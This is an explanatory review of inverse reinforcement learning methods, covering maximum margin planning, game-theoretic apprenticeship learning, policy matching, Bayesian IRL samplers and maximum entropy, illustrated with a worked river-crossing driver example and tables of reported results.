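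Any fast planner can therefore do this step. Ratliff and colleagues used A*, a standard search algorithm that finds the lowest-cost route while examining only part of the map. A* needs every cost to be positive, so the program corrects the weights after each update to keep the costs positive. The alternative is to write the whole problem as one quadratic program, which is at least as hard as solving an MDP by linear programming. Many route-planning problems are too big for a general solver to represent.

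The learning loop has three steps:

1. On each map, run the planner with the bonus and record the feature totals μᵢ* of the route it returns.
2. Compare them with the teacher's totals μᵢ.
3. Update the weights: w becomes w − α [ λw + (1/n) Σ (μᵢ* − μᵢ) ].

Here α is the step size, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The update raises the weights of features that the teacher's route has more of than the rival route, and lowers the weights of those that the rival has more of. The quantity in brackets is a subgradient, which generalizes the slope to functions with kinks. The objective has kinks because the best rival can switch from one route to another as w changes.

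For the regular driver, with α = 0.5 and λ negligible, two updates are enough. The last three columns of this table give each route's value plus its bonus.

| Route | Loss | w = (0, 0) | w = (0.5, −0.5) | w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, main street (demonstrated) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bridge, back streets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tunnel, main street | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tunnel, back streets | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

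The planner returns the tunnel and back streets twice, and each time the weights move by (0.5, −0.5). After that, no other route, even with its bonus, beats the demonstrated one.

With a constant step size, the weights quickly get close to the best answer and stay there. With shrinking steps, they converge to it, but more slowly. The method can also learn from one map at a time. If some set of weights fits every example with the full margin, the total loss over n maps grows only slightly faster than the square root of n, regardless of the maps' size.

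### When the teacher is not clearly best

Real demonstrations are often not clearly best under any reward. A tired driver takes a detour, or two routes are about equally good and people use both. No weights then give every demonstrated route its lead. Ratliff and colleagues deal with this by letting each example fall short by an amount ξᵢ, called its slack, and charging for it:

minimize (λ/2) ‖w‖² + (1/n) Σ ξᵢ

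subject to w · μᵢ + ξᵢ ≥ w · μ(y) + Lᵢ(y), for every route y on map i

(Their full version can also square the slack, as they did in their experiments, and adjust for the length of each route.)

The irregular driver took the bridge on three trips in ten and the back streets on four. Only zero weights made this driver optimal, but they require a slack of 2 on every trip, because a route that differs in both choices scores just as well. Under the weights (−1, −1), a trip by the tunnel and main street needs no slack. Taking the bridge adds 2, and so does taking the back streets, so the average is 1.4 per trip. For small λ, no weights do better, so the method returns (−1, −1).

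These weights are at least usable, but the best route under them is always the tunnel and main street. The method has in effect kept only the option the driver took most often at each choice. It would give the bridge exactly the same weight for a driver who crossed it on one trip in ten, so it discards the frequencies that might show how much the driver dislikes the bridge.

This matters less if the aim is to predict the teacher's usual route. Ratliff and colleagues say their method does not assume that any real reward lies behind the behaviour. They regard the ability to match feature expectations as a stronger assumption, because matching them guarantees so much.

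### A game against the worst reward

Syed and Schapire objected that an apprentice that matches its teacher cannot surpass it. Their method relies on the fact that a designer often knows which features are good or bad, even without knowing how to weigh them. For example, someone who can't say how many lane changes are as bad as one collision still knows that collisions are bad. They therefore write every feature so that more of it is better, putting a minus sign in front of the bad ones, and require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1.

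They then treat learning as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies, ψ. An imaginary opponent chooses the weights, trying to make the apprentice look as bad as possible beside the demonstrator. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]

The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses w first, and the apprentice can then reply with the best policy for w, which scores at least as well as the demonstrator. The value is positive whenever some mixture of policies beats the demonstrator on every feature, because the opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice's advantage is smallest.

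The older method fits the same formula. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) showed that the two methods differ in which rewards the opponent may choose. If w can be any vector of length at most 1, with positive or negative entries, the opponent's best result is the distance between μ(ψ) and μ_E, so the apprentice can do no better than match the demonstrator.

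There are too many policies to solve the game directly, so Syed and Schapire adapted an algorithm that Freund and Schapire had devised for very large games:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Compute the best policy for the current weights, and its feature expectations.
3. Multiply each weight by a factor that is smaller the better the new policy does on that feature relative to the demonstrator. Rescale the weights to sum to 1.
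4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then return a mixture that gives all T policies equal probability.

The weight therefore shifts towards features on which the apprentice falls short of the expert. The exact rule multiplies the weight on feature i by β raised to the power ((1 − γ)(μ(i) − μ_E(i)) + 2)/4, where β is a number below 1 that depends on k and T. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's method, this one doesn't need a quadratic program at the end.

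Syed and Schapire proved that, with enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture's value is very likely to be at least V(π_E) + v* − ε. This is a lower limit with no matching upper limit. If the other sources of error are zero, the number of rounds that suffices is

T ≥ 81 ln k / (2 (ε(1 − γ))²)

so it grows with log k, where Abbeel and Ng's bound grew with k log k. The reason is that a neglected feature starts with a weight of 1/k and grows by multiplication, and multiplication takes only about log k rounds to undo a division by k. For 15 features and ε(1 − γ) = 0.1, the formula gives about 11,000 rounds, which is no improvement on the earlier figure because the constants are larger. The saving appears when there are many features. Going from 15 features to 1,500 multiplies this bound by 2.7 and the older one by more than 100.

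A player's regret is how much worse its choices did, over all rounds, than the best single choice in hindsight. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) bounds the apprentice's shortfall by the policy player's regret, the reward player's regret, and an error from having finitely many demonstrations. This allows the learner to start without a model of the environment.

If the designer knows that the bridge and the back streets are both bad, they can reverse the signs of both features, which makes the irregular river driver's feature expectations (−0.3, −0.4). Any positive weights then make the tunnel and main street the best route, so the apprentice chooses it in every round and scores (0, 0). Its lead over the driver is 0.3 if only the bridge matters, 0.4 if only the back streets do, and something in between otherwise. The value of the game is the smallest of these leads, 0.3.

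### Two bad teachers on a highway

Syed and Schapire tested their algorithm against the projection method in a highway simulator like Abbeel and Ng's. The car had three speeds, and the three features were for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove at top speed and ignored collisions, while the other drove slowly, tried to hit cars and went off the road on purpose. In a third condition, with no demonstrator, the algorithm found the policy with the best worst-case value, which it can do by setting μ_E to zero.

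| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection method | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game method | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection method | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game method | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game method, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The projection method copied both drivers, including their faults. The game method improved on both, but the apprentice drove more safely when it learned from the slow driver, who was the worse of the two. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, explains why the apprentice that learned from the fast driver still hit a car every two seconds. The opponent could put all the weight on speed, and then any slower policy would score below the fast driver. The apprentice therefore had to keep to top speed and avoid what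 it could. The slow driver was so poor on every feature that the apprentice could beat it while driving safely.

The table also suggests that the apprentice learned nothing from the bad demonstrator, since the result was the same with no demonstrator. The improvement came from the three signs the researchers supplied. Using that knowledge was fair, but the test was small, and its features captured everything that was wrong with the driving.

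### Careless, or better informed?

The river driver's case is less clear. If the two features are all that matter, the driver was careless on three trips in ten and the apprentice is right to avoid the bridge. But if the tunnel was jammed on exactly those three mornings and the driver had heard about it on the radio, the driver was never stuck. An apprentice that always takes the tunnel would then be stuck on 30% of trips, while a matching apprentice, which crosses the bridge on a random 30% of trips, would be stuck on 21%.

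As with the rush-hour toll, the feature totals don't reveal what is missing. Syed and Schapire's theorem, like Abbeel and Ng's, allows for imperfect features, with an error term of up to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in any state. But a designer who had never thought about traffic jams would set this term to zero. The more the apprentice departs from the driver, the more its performance depends on the feature list being complete, and I see no reason to expect a list of two features to be complete. Sometimes the only evidence of a missing feature is a habit of the driver's that the listed features don't explain.

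A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can enter it twice, once negated. Syed proves that the apprentice must then match the demonstrator on that feature. If the bridge were entered both ways, the apprentice would cross it on 30% of trips, as the demonstrator does. Syed also shows that rescaling the features, say from miles per hour to kilometres per hour, can change which policy is best in the worst case.

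### The same game as a linear program

In 2008 Syed and colleagues solved the game with a single linear program. Because the opponent's best choice is always a single feature, the linear program maximizes the smallest lead on any of the k features, with constraints that keep visits to each state consistent with the transition probabilities. They report that on a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 features and an optimal demonstrator, the method reached 95% of the demonstrator's value in 11 seconds, compared with 2,321 seconds for multiplicative weights. The method needs an explicit model of the environment.

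The linear program was faster than multiplicative weights but did worse with flawed demonstrators. One demonstrator, who drove fast but was mediocre at everything else, scored 8.25 on average over 10,000 random choices of the true weights. The linear program's apprentice averaged 8.84 and the multiplicative-weights apprentice 9.83. The river example suggests how this can happen. If the bridge is entered as both good and bad, and the back streets only as bad, v* is zero, and any share of back streets up to 40% achieves it. A linear program may return any of these shares. Multiplicative weights always keeps some weight on avoiding the back streets, so its apprentice never uses them. Syed suspects that a similar property explains the difference in scores.

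### Matching choices instead of totals

Neu and Szepesvári, whose paper on gradient methods first appeared in 2007, judged a reward by the choices it leads to. For each state the demonstrator visited, their method compares the demonstrator's action frequencies with those of a policy computed from w. It then adjusts w to reduce the sum of the squared differences, giving more weight to the states visited most often. Like direct copying, the method tries to match the demonstrator's actions, but because its policy comes from a reward, it also covers states the demonstrator did not visit.

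An optimal policy jumps from one action to another as w changes, so there is no slope to follow. The method therefore uses Boltzmann choice, with action probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The rationality parameter β is used here to smooth the policy, not to describe human error. When the reward is w · φ, the slope of Q with respect to each weight is the expected discounted total of the matching feature from that state and action onwards, which the program can compute in almost the same way as a value.

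Many different weights give the same policy, and an ordinary gradient step depends on the units of the features. Natural gradients avoid this dependence by measuring a step by how much it changes the policy. Neu and Szepesvári cared about units because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on them too. A gap of ε in one feature is harmless if the true weight on it is small, but the loss is a thousand times larger if the feature's true scale is a thousand times larger.

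They tested the method on 10 by 10 grids with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. The mean error was 0.005 with natural gradients and 0.047 with Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method. After they added random noise to the features, the errors were 0.016 and 0.247. With ordinary gradients, the error was 0.001 on the original features and 0.138 with the noise. Error was measured as distance from the demonstrator's policy, which policy matching minimizes and the max-margin method does not. A policy can differ from the demonstrator's in many states and still earn as much reward, so the results show better imitation more clearly than better performance.

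### Five methods learn to parse

Neu and Szepesvári (2008), in *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared five methods on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure as a tree. A parser can build the tree step by step, so a partial tree can serve as a state, applying a grammar rule as an action, and the rule's score as the reward. The demonstrations are trees drawn by human annotators. The features count how often each rule appears, and there were 3,392 weights to learn.

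The methods proved to be closely related once they were written in one notation. Most of them repeatedly subtract the learner's feature totals from the demonstrator's and add a multiple of the difference to the weights w. Maximum margin planning becomes the perceptron if its loss and its preference for short weight vectors are removed. Syed and Schapire's method makes the same update by multiplying the weights instead of adding to them, and assumes their signs are known. The projection method uses the additive update with a special choice of step sizes. The maximum-entropy method of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues replaces the learner's single best route with an average over many.

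Neu and Szepesvári trained the parsers on sentences of up to 15 words from the Wall Street Journal, using about 30,000 hours of computing time. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases it finds. The baseline scores each rule by its frequency in the training trees. Cross-validation repeats the test on ten different splits of the data.

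| Method | Single test set | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| Projection | 76.8 | not reported |
| Multiplicative weights | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| Perceptron | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 87.3 | 88.3 |
| Maximum margin planning | 87.9 | 88.5 |
| Policy matching | 88.0 | 88.3 |

Policy matching performed best on the single test set, and its lead grew when the researchers tuned a penalty on large weights for each method. With this tuning, it reduced the baseline's error by 26%, compared with 21% for maximum entropy. In cross-validation, the top three methods did not differ significantly, but all three were significantly better than the perceptron and multiplicative weights.

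The paper's introduction groups the projection method with those two weaker methods, but the method scored far below even the baseline. The comparison put it at a disadvantage because Neu and Szepesvári left out the final mixing of policies, on which Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends. They wanted a parser that always returns the same tree for a sentence, so they kept the single set of weights that did best on a separate set of sentences.

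## How does a Bayesian learner weigh rewards against a fallible expert's actions?

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every candidate reward. It starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives the rewards before seeing any behaviour, and revises them with each observed action to get the posterior. The revision takes into account how often the river driver strays from the usual route, which maximum margin planning does not use when it selects a single list of weights. Ramachandran and Amir developed the Bayesian approach in 2007 for experts who make mistakes and whose actions the learner has seen in only some of the states.

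### How a reward predicts actions

To revise its probabilities, the learner needs the likelihood, which is how probable the observed actions would be if a given reward were true. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximize total reward and not, for example, exploring at random. They also assume that the expert's policy stays fixed over time, so the learner can multiply the probabilities of the separate actions to get the likelihood.

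The probability of an action depends on Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. Most later papers write it as

P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. This is Boltzmann choice, which Neu and Szepesvári used to smooth a policy. Here the rationality parameter β describes the expert. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the expert picks the best action more reliably. For any β above zero, costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Whether people choose this way is a separate question, and scoring one choice at a time also biases the model towards routes with few branches.

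Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(actions | R) × P(R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

### Two explanations for ten trips

Suppose the learner considers only two explanations for the river driver's ten trips, three of which went over the bridge and four through the back streets. Under the weights (−1, −0.5) the driver dislikes both, while under (−1, 0.5) the driver dislikes the bridge just as much but likes the back streets. The prior gives each explanation a probability of 50%.

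The two explanations predict the same crossings, so the three trips over the bridge don't help to separate them. The second choice, between the main street and the back streets, does help, because each trip on the main street multiplies the odds in favour of the first weights by exp(0.5β) and each trip through the back streets divides those odds by the same amount. After six trips on the main street and four through the back streets, the odds are exp(β) to 1.

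| β | Chance of back streets under (−1, −0.5) | Chance of back streets under (−1, 0.5) | Probability of (−1, −0.5) after ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | 73% |
| 4 | 12% | 88% | 98% |

Every row uses the same ten trips, so the difference between 73% and 98% comes entirely from how competent the learner assumes the driver to be.

The 98% means only that the first explanation fits less badly than the second. With β = 4, both predict that the driver will take the bridge on fewer than 2% of trips, but the actual figure was 30%. Under the first weights, the ten trips are about 5,300 times as probable with β = 1 as with β = 4.

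Ramachandran and Amir treat β as given. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, gave β its own prior and estimated it together with the reward, so the ten trips could provide evidence against β = 4. This works only if the prior also constrains the size of the weights, because the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the weights. A driver with weights (−0.25, −0.125) and β = 4 behaves exactly like one with weights (−1, −0.5) and β = 1.

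### What the learner believes beforehand

The prior matters most where the demonstrations have nothing to add. For example, raising the reward of every state by the same amount changes none of the action probabilities, so no number of trips can reveal whether it has happened. Ramachandran and Amir infer a separate reward for each state, and they propose several priors:

- The uniform prior makes every reward between −R_max and R_max equally probable. It suits a learner who knows nothing else about the task.
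- The Gaussian and Laplace priors peak at zero, for tasks in which most states hardly matter. The Laplace prior has a sharper peak and fatter tails, so it more readily allows a few large rewards among many tiny ones.
- The Beta prior is for planning tasks with a few valuable goals. It is highest at both ends of the range of rewards. The printed formula is symmetric, however, so it expects as many high rewards as low ones.
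- The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of neighbouring states.

The Ising prior is proportional to

exp( −J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s) )

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours. If J is negative, neighbours tend to have similar rewards, and H shifts the general level. Ramachandran and Amir used this prior for adventure games, in which a state lists facts such as whether the player has the key and whether the door is locked. Neighbouring states differ in one fact. Once the player has picked up the treasure chest, the locked door no longer matters, so the two states that differ only in the door should have similar rewards.

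The choice of prior also connects this approach to the earliest IRL algorithms. Ramachandran and Amir state, without giving a proof, that Ng and Russell's method returns the most probable reward under a Laplace prior when the learner knows the expert's whole policy and that policy is optimal. The logarithm of a Laplace prior acts as a penalty on the total size of the rewards, and Ng and Russell's linear program already included a penalty of this kind.

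### Acting on the average reward

An apprentice still has to choose one policy. Ramachandran and Amir average the rewards, weighting each by its posterior probability, and follow the best policy for this mean reward. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, its value under the mean reward equals its average value over the posterior, so the policy that is best for the mean reward also has the highest average value.

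With β = 1, the river driver's mean weights are (−1, −0.23), so the apprentice takes the tunnel and the main street. This choice loses nothing if the first weights are right and 0.5 per trip if the second are, so its expected loss is 0.13. Taking the back streets instead would have an expected loss of 0.37.

Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every norm, meaning every standard way of combining the losses from different states into one number, but their proof establishes it only for the sum of the losses. It can fail for other norms, such as the one that takes the largest loss. Suppose that rewards X and Y are equally probable and a driver faces two separate crossings, each with a bridge and a tunnel. At the first, the bridge's reward is 10 lower than the tunnel's under X and 11 higher under Y. At the second, it is 10 lower under Y and 11 higher under X. The bridge has the higher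 mean reward at both crossings, but if the driver takes both bridges, the larger of the two losses is always 10. A driver who takes the first bridge and the second tunnel loses 10 and 11 under X but nothing under Y, so the larger loss averages only 5.5. An apprentice rarely needs the stronger claim, because the optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest expected value from every starting state.

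### PolicyWalk

With more than a few states there are far too many rewards to average one by one. Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that wander through the possibilities and spend time in each region in proportion to its probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, has six steps:

1. Pick a random reward from a grid of possible rewards, and compute its optimal policy π.
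2. Pick one of the neighbouring rewards on the grid at random.
3. Compute the value of every action under the new reward, assuming that the expert follows π afterwards.
4. If some action now beats the one that π takes, improve π until it is optimal for the new reward.
5. Move to the new reward if it is more probable than the old one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay with the old reward and policy.
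6. Go back to step 2. After many rounds, average the rewards along the way.

Solving the whole MDP for every proposed reward would be slow. PolicyWalk saves time because the values in step 3 are linear in the reward while π stays the same, and because a small change in the reward usually needs only a small change in the policy.

For the river driver with β = 1 and the same two candidates, a proposed move from the first weights to the second is accepted with probability exp(−1), or 37%, while a move back is always accepted. The walk therefore spends 73% of its time at the first weights, which matches their posterior probability.

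### The denominator

PolicyWalk uses only ratios of probabilities, so any factor that is the same for all rewards cancels. Ramachandran and Amir write the probability of an action as exp(βQ*) divided by a normalizing constant. They then merge all the constants into a single one, Z′, and print the posterior as

P(R | actions) = (1/Z′) exp( β Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ) ) P(R)

where the sum runs over the observed actions. They remark that Z′ is hard to compute but that the sampler doesn't need it. But if the probabilities of the actions in each state are to add up to 1, each constant must be the sum in the denominator of Boltzmann choice, which changes with the reward. Taken literally, the printed posterior leaves out something that does not cancel.

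For the river driver, Q* summed over the twenty choices is −5 under the first weights and 4 under the second. The second total is higher mainly because those weights make a reward of 0.5 available on every trip, whether or not the driver collects it. Without the denominators, the odds are exp(9β) to 1 in favour of the second weights, or about 8,000 to 1 when β = 1. Those weights imply that the driver likes the back streets, even though the driver avoided them more often than not.

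In general, with a uniform prior, the literal formula is highest when every state has the maximum reward. This constant reward is one of the trivial answers that IRL had to exclude from the start. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) explains that the normalizer prevents this, because a reward gains no advantage by raising the score of every trajectory.

Later papers mostly include the denominator. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), and Brown and Niekum (2017) both include it and attribute the full formula to Ramachandran and Amir. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis read the 2007 posterior literally, without a denominator, and called it an "ad hoc choice" that was "probably the weakest point" of the approach. The 2007 paper does not make clear which version was used in its experiments. Even the literal formula would raise the rewards of the states that the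 expert visits most, so either version could have produced reasonable results.

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, worked out when a learner can safely drop the normalizer. Their robots score whole trajectories, so the normalizer sums over every trajectory the person could have shown. Dropping it is harmless if it is the same for all rewards. For a weighted sum of features, with weights of length 1, this requires the feature totals of the possible trajectories to form a sphere around zero, which those of the river routes do not. In simulations of pushing a box, closing a door and pouring coffee, with 100 simulated teachers for each task, the robots that ignored the normalizer made the largest errors.

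Hoegerman and Losey list *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) among the works that may ignore the normalizer, although that paper's formula includes it. Omitting the normalizer is somewhat understandable for a robot arm, because a sum over a continuous space of trajectories can't be computed exactly. Hoegerman and Losey's own method avoids the sum by drawing an extra, artificial trajectory so that the normalizers cancel. When each state has only a few actions, the sum takes almost no time to compute.

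### Small rewards and a fast sampler

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with a uniform prior, PolicyWalk gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of states, N. Their proof leaves out the denominators in the likelihood, but this is easy to fix. The log-likelihood still varies by a limited amount when they are included, which is nearly all the proof requires.

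The size of the rewards is a more serious difficulty. The bound contains the factor

exp( 4βN R_max / (1 − γ) )

which would grow exponentially with the number of states. The proof avoids this by requiring R_max to shrink in proportion to 1/N. Even then the factor can be enormous. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/N, it is exp(40), or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

Limiting rewards to small values changes the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir say this limit is not really a restriction, because one can scale the rewards up again after computing the mean. Rescaling does leave the optimal policy unchanged, but it happens after the likelihood has used the small rewards. If β stays the same, smaller rewards imply an expert who hardly distinguishes good actions from bad ones. For the river driver with β = 4, making both candidates ten times smaller lowers the probability of the first from 98% to 60%. Keeping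 the assumed expertise the same requires raising β in proportion to N, which brings back the exponential growth. The proof also uses N as a limit on the number of observed actions, so more demonstrations would weaken the guarantee.

### Tests on random problems and adventure games

For their main experiment, Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states and drew the rewards from a Gaussian distribution. They used demonstrations from two kinds of simulated expert. One learned by Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions by trial and error, and the researchers stopped its training when its policy was nearly optimal. The other planned slightly fewer steps ahead than the task required. Neither expert followed the Boltzmann choice rule that the learner assumed.

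With a uniform prior, PolicyWalk's reward estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method, and its policies lost less value. The paper reports these results only as graphs and gives no value for β. The policy result is more convincing because a method's estimates can be far from the true rewards just by being on a different scale, and rescaling rewards doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. The paper did not compare PolicyWalk with Abbeel and Ng's method or maximum margin planning, both of which already existed.

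To check the posterior, Ramachandran and Amir took a problem with 16 states and collected randomly generated rewards that had led the expert to the same trajectory. They plotted these rewards for two of the states beside samples from PolicyWalk, and judged the two sets of points very close. For the adventure games, they filled dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior gave clearly more accurate rewards than the uniform and Gaussian priors, which suggests that knowing how states are related can make up for some missing demonstrations.

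Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis had less success with PolicyWalk on random MDPs and mazes. Their version improved only slightly on its starting point, a reward from Ng and Russell's method, and did worse from most other starting points. Their own sampler, which used the full Boltzmann formula and an unknown β, consistently found policies better than the demonstrator's. They attributed PolicyWalk's poor results to its restrictive prior, but the rule for accepting a new reward in their version of PolicyWalk had no denominator, which could also explain the results.

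### The most probable reward instead of the average

Ramachandran and Amir preferred the posterior mean to the most probable reward because a posterior often has several separate peaks, and the highest may not be typical. Choi and Kim argued for the most probable reward, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. They objected that the mean averages over many rewards that conflict with the observed actions, so it may conflict with those actions too.

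One example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero between them, so the best policy is to try to move right in every state. The learner sees the expert do this in all five states and knows the three middle rewards. Even so, under the posterior mean reward, the best action in the leftmost state is to stay there. The MAP reward gives the correct policy in every state.

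This does not contradict the theorem about the mean, which concerns the average loss over all probable rewards. The mean can still do worse for a particular one. The prior in the example also helps the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim centred it on the true values, 0.1 and 1, but allowed only rewards between 0 and 1. This truncation leaves the prior's peak at the true values but moves its average to about 0.47 and 0.54. The objection also holds with a uniform prior, under which the MAP reward still gave the right policy and the mean gave the wrong action in two states.

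Choi and Kim also compared the MAP and mean estimates on 24-by-24 and 32-by-32 grids, and reported that MAP was consistently better. Their figures support this for the Gaussian prior, the distribution that generated the rewards. With the uniform prior, MAP produced the better policy in three of the four comparisons, but its weights were further from the true weights in all four. In a car race, a demonstrator who liked speed took about 20 steps to reach the goal, the MAP apprentice 25 and the mean apprentice 33.

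MAP estimation is faster because it searches for one peak of the posterior instead of exploring all of it. Choi and Kim could not report sampler results for the problems with the most features. They also showed that several earlier methods are MAP estimates with different likelihoods. For example, in maximum margin planning without its loss function, the preference for short weight vectors acts as a Gaussian prior. But MAP estimation returns a single reward, with no measure of how uncertain the learner should be about it.

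### Working backwards from values

Most of PolicyWalk's effort goes into finding the optimal values for each proposed reward. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the order. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes the values Q* and works out the reward that would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[ max Q*(s′, b) ]

The maximum is over the actions b in the next state s′. Evaluating the formula takes one subtraction for each state and action, and no planning. Once a soft version replaces the maximum, the formula is also smooth enough for the sampler to follow the slope of the posterior and make large moves that it rarely rejects.

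On a 3 by 3 grid, ValueWalk and PolicyWalk produced posteriors that did not differ significantly. The table gives the time each method needed to produce the equivalent of one independent sample. The middle column is for a version of PolicyWalk that also uses gradients.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with slopes | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
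| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, following slopes made PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working from values gave a further factor of 24.

The posterior for the small grid also showed an ambiguity that a single estimate would have hidden. The expert always headed for the goal, which had a true reward of 10, but the posterior allowed the goal's reward to be slightly negative. Reaching the goal ended the task, so the expert might have gone there to escape worse states.

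ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems, taking 2 to 19 hours on three standard control tasks. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) also works from values but replaces sampling with a neural network that outputs an approximate posterior. On 100 random grids, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. It was also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels. After 20 demonstrations of each game, it averaged 19.7 points at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns only a single estimate.

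### Choosing what to ask

A learner that tracks its own uncertainty can request the demonstrations that would help most. To decide between the two explanations of the river driver, for example, it would query the back streets, because both explanations predict the same behaviour at the crossing. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced active querying to IRL. Their learner queries the state where it is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities.

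Uncertainty about the expert's actions is not always worth removing. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner may already know which action is best and be unsure only how often the expert takes it. A later rule, under which the learner requests whole trajectories where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, can fail completely. Their test grid included a jail that the agent could never leave. All actions there were equally good, so the expert's choices stayed unpredictable however many the learner saw, and the learner requested trajectories from the jail every time.

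Bajgar and colleagues' own rule, PAC-EIG, targets possible mistakes by the apprentice. For each state and each alternative action, it classes the apprentice's choice as correct, nearly correct or wrong by more than a set amount. It then selects the demonstration expected to reveal most about these classes. Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound on the expected number of queries needed to reach a policy whose loss is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They describe it as the first such guarantee for active IRL with noisy experts, though Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already bounded the number of samples for an active method.

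The limit is too loose to plan with. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion queries. A version of the rule that gives more weight to the apprentice's most-visited states reached the same standard within 50 queries on random 100-cell grids. That version clearly beat the earlier rules when the agent had only two possible starting points. When the agent could start anywhere on a smaller grid, a 2018 rule that queries the expert at the state where the apprentice risks the largest loss did about as well.

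The guarantee also assumes that the learner has the correct value of β. If its value is too high, the learner will become confident too quickly and may stop querying the expert before its policy is good enough.

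## How does maximum entropy turn noisy demonstrations into one model of behaviour?

An apprentice can match a demonstrator's feature totals in many ways, and Abbeel and Ng's method returns whichever mixture of policies its search reaches. In a one-page workshop abstract, Ziebart and colleagues proposed choosing the probability distribution over routes that matches the totals and has the highest entropy, which means it spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow. Their 2008 paper turned this rule into a model of noisy behaviour with a single set of reward weights. The basic model assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, as turning onto a road does. Handling random outcomes later required a different formulation.

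### Many mixtures with the same totals

The irregular river driver takes the bridge on 30% of trips and the back streets on 40%. These totals don't determine x, the share of trips that use both. The driver takes the bridge without the back streets on 0.3 − x of the trips, the back streets without the bridge on 0.4 − x, and neither on 0.3 + x. Any x from 0 to 0.3 matches the totals exactly.

| x | Neither | Back streets only | Bridge only | Both | Entropy |
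|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.09 |
| 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The last column is the entropy, −Σ P ln P, summed over the routes and measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when one route is certain and reaches ln 4, about 1.39, when all four are equally likely.

The top and bottom rows are the two mixtures that matched the driver at the start. Each gives one route a probability of zero, although the totals contain no evidence that the driver never takes it. The middle row has the highest entropy of any matching distribution. Its two choices are independent (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12), so the driver is as likely to use the back streets after the bridge as after the tunnel.

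The maximum-entropy principle comes from physics. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, argued that someone with partial knowledge should use the highest-entropy distribution consistent with that knowledge, because it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other choice would assume something the evidence doesn't support. Jaynes showed that the usual calculations of statistical mechanics follow from this principle without further physical argument.

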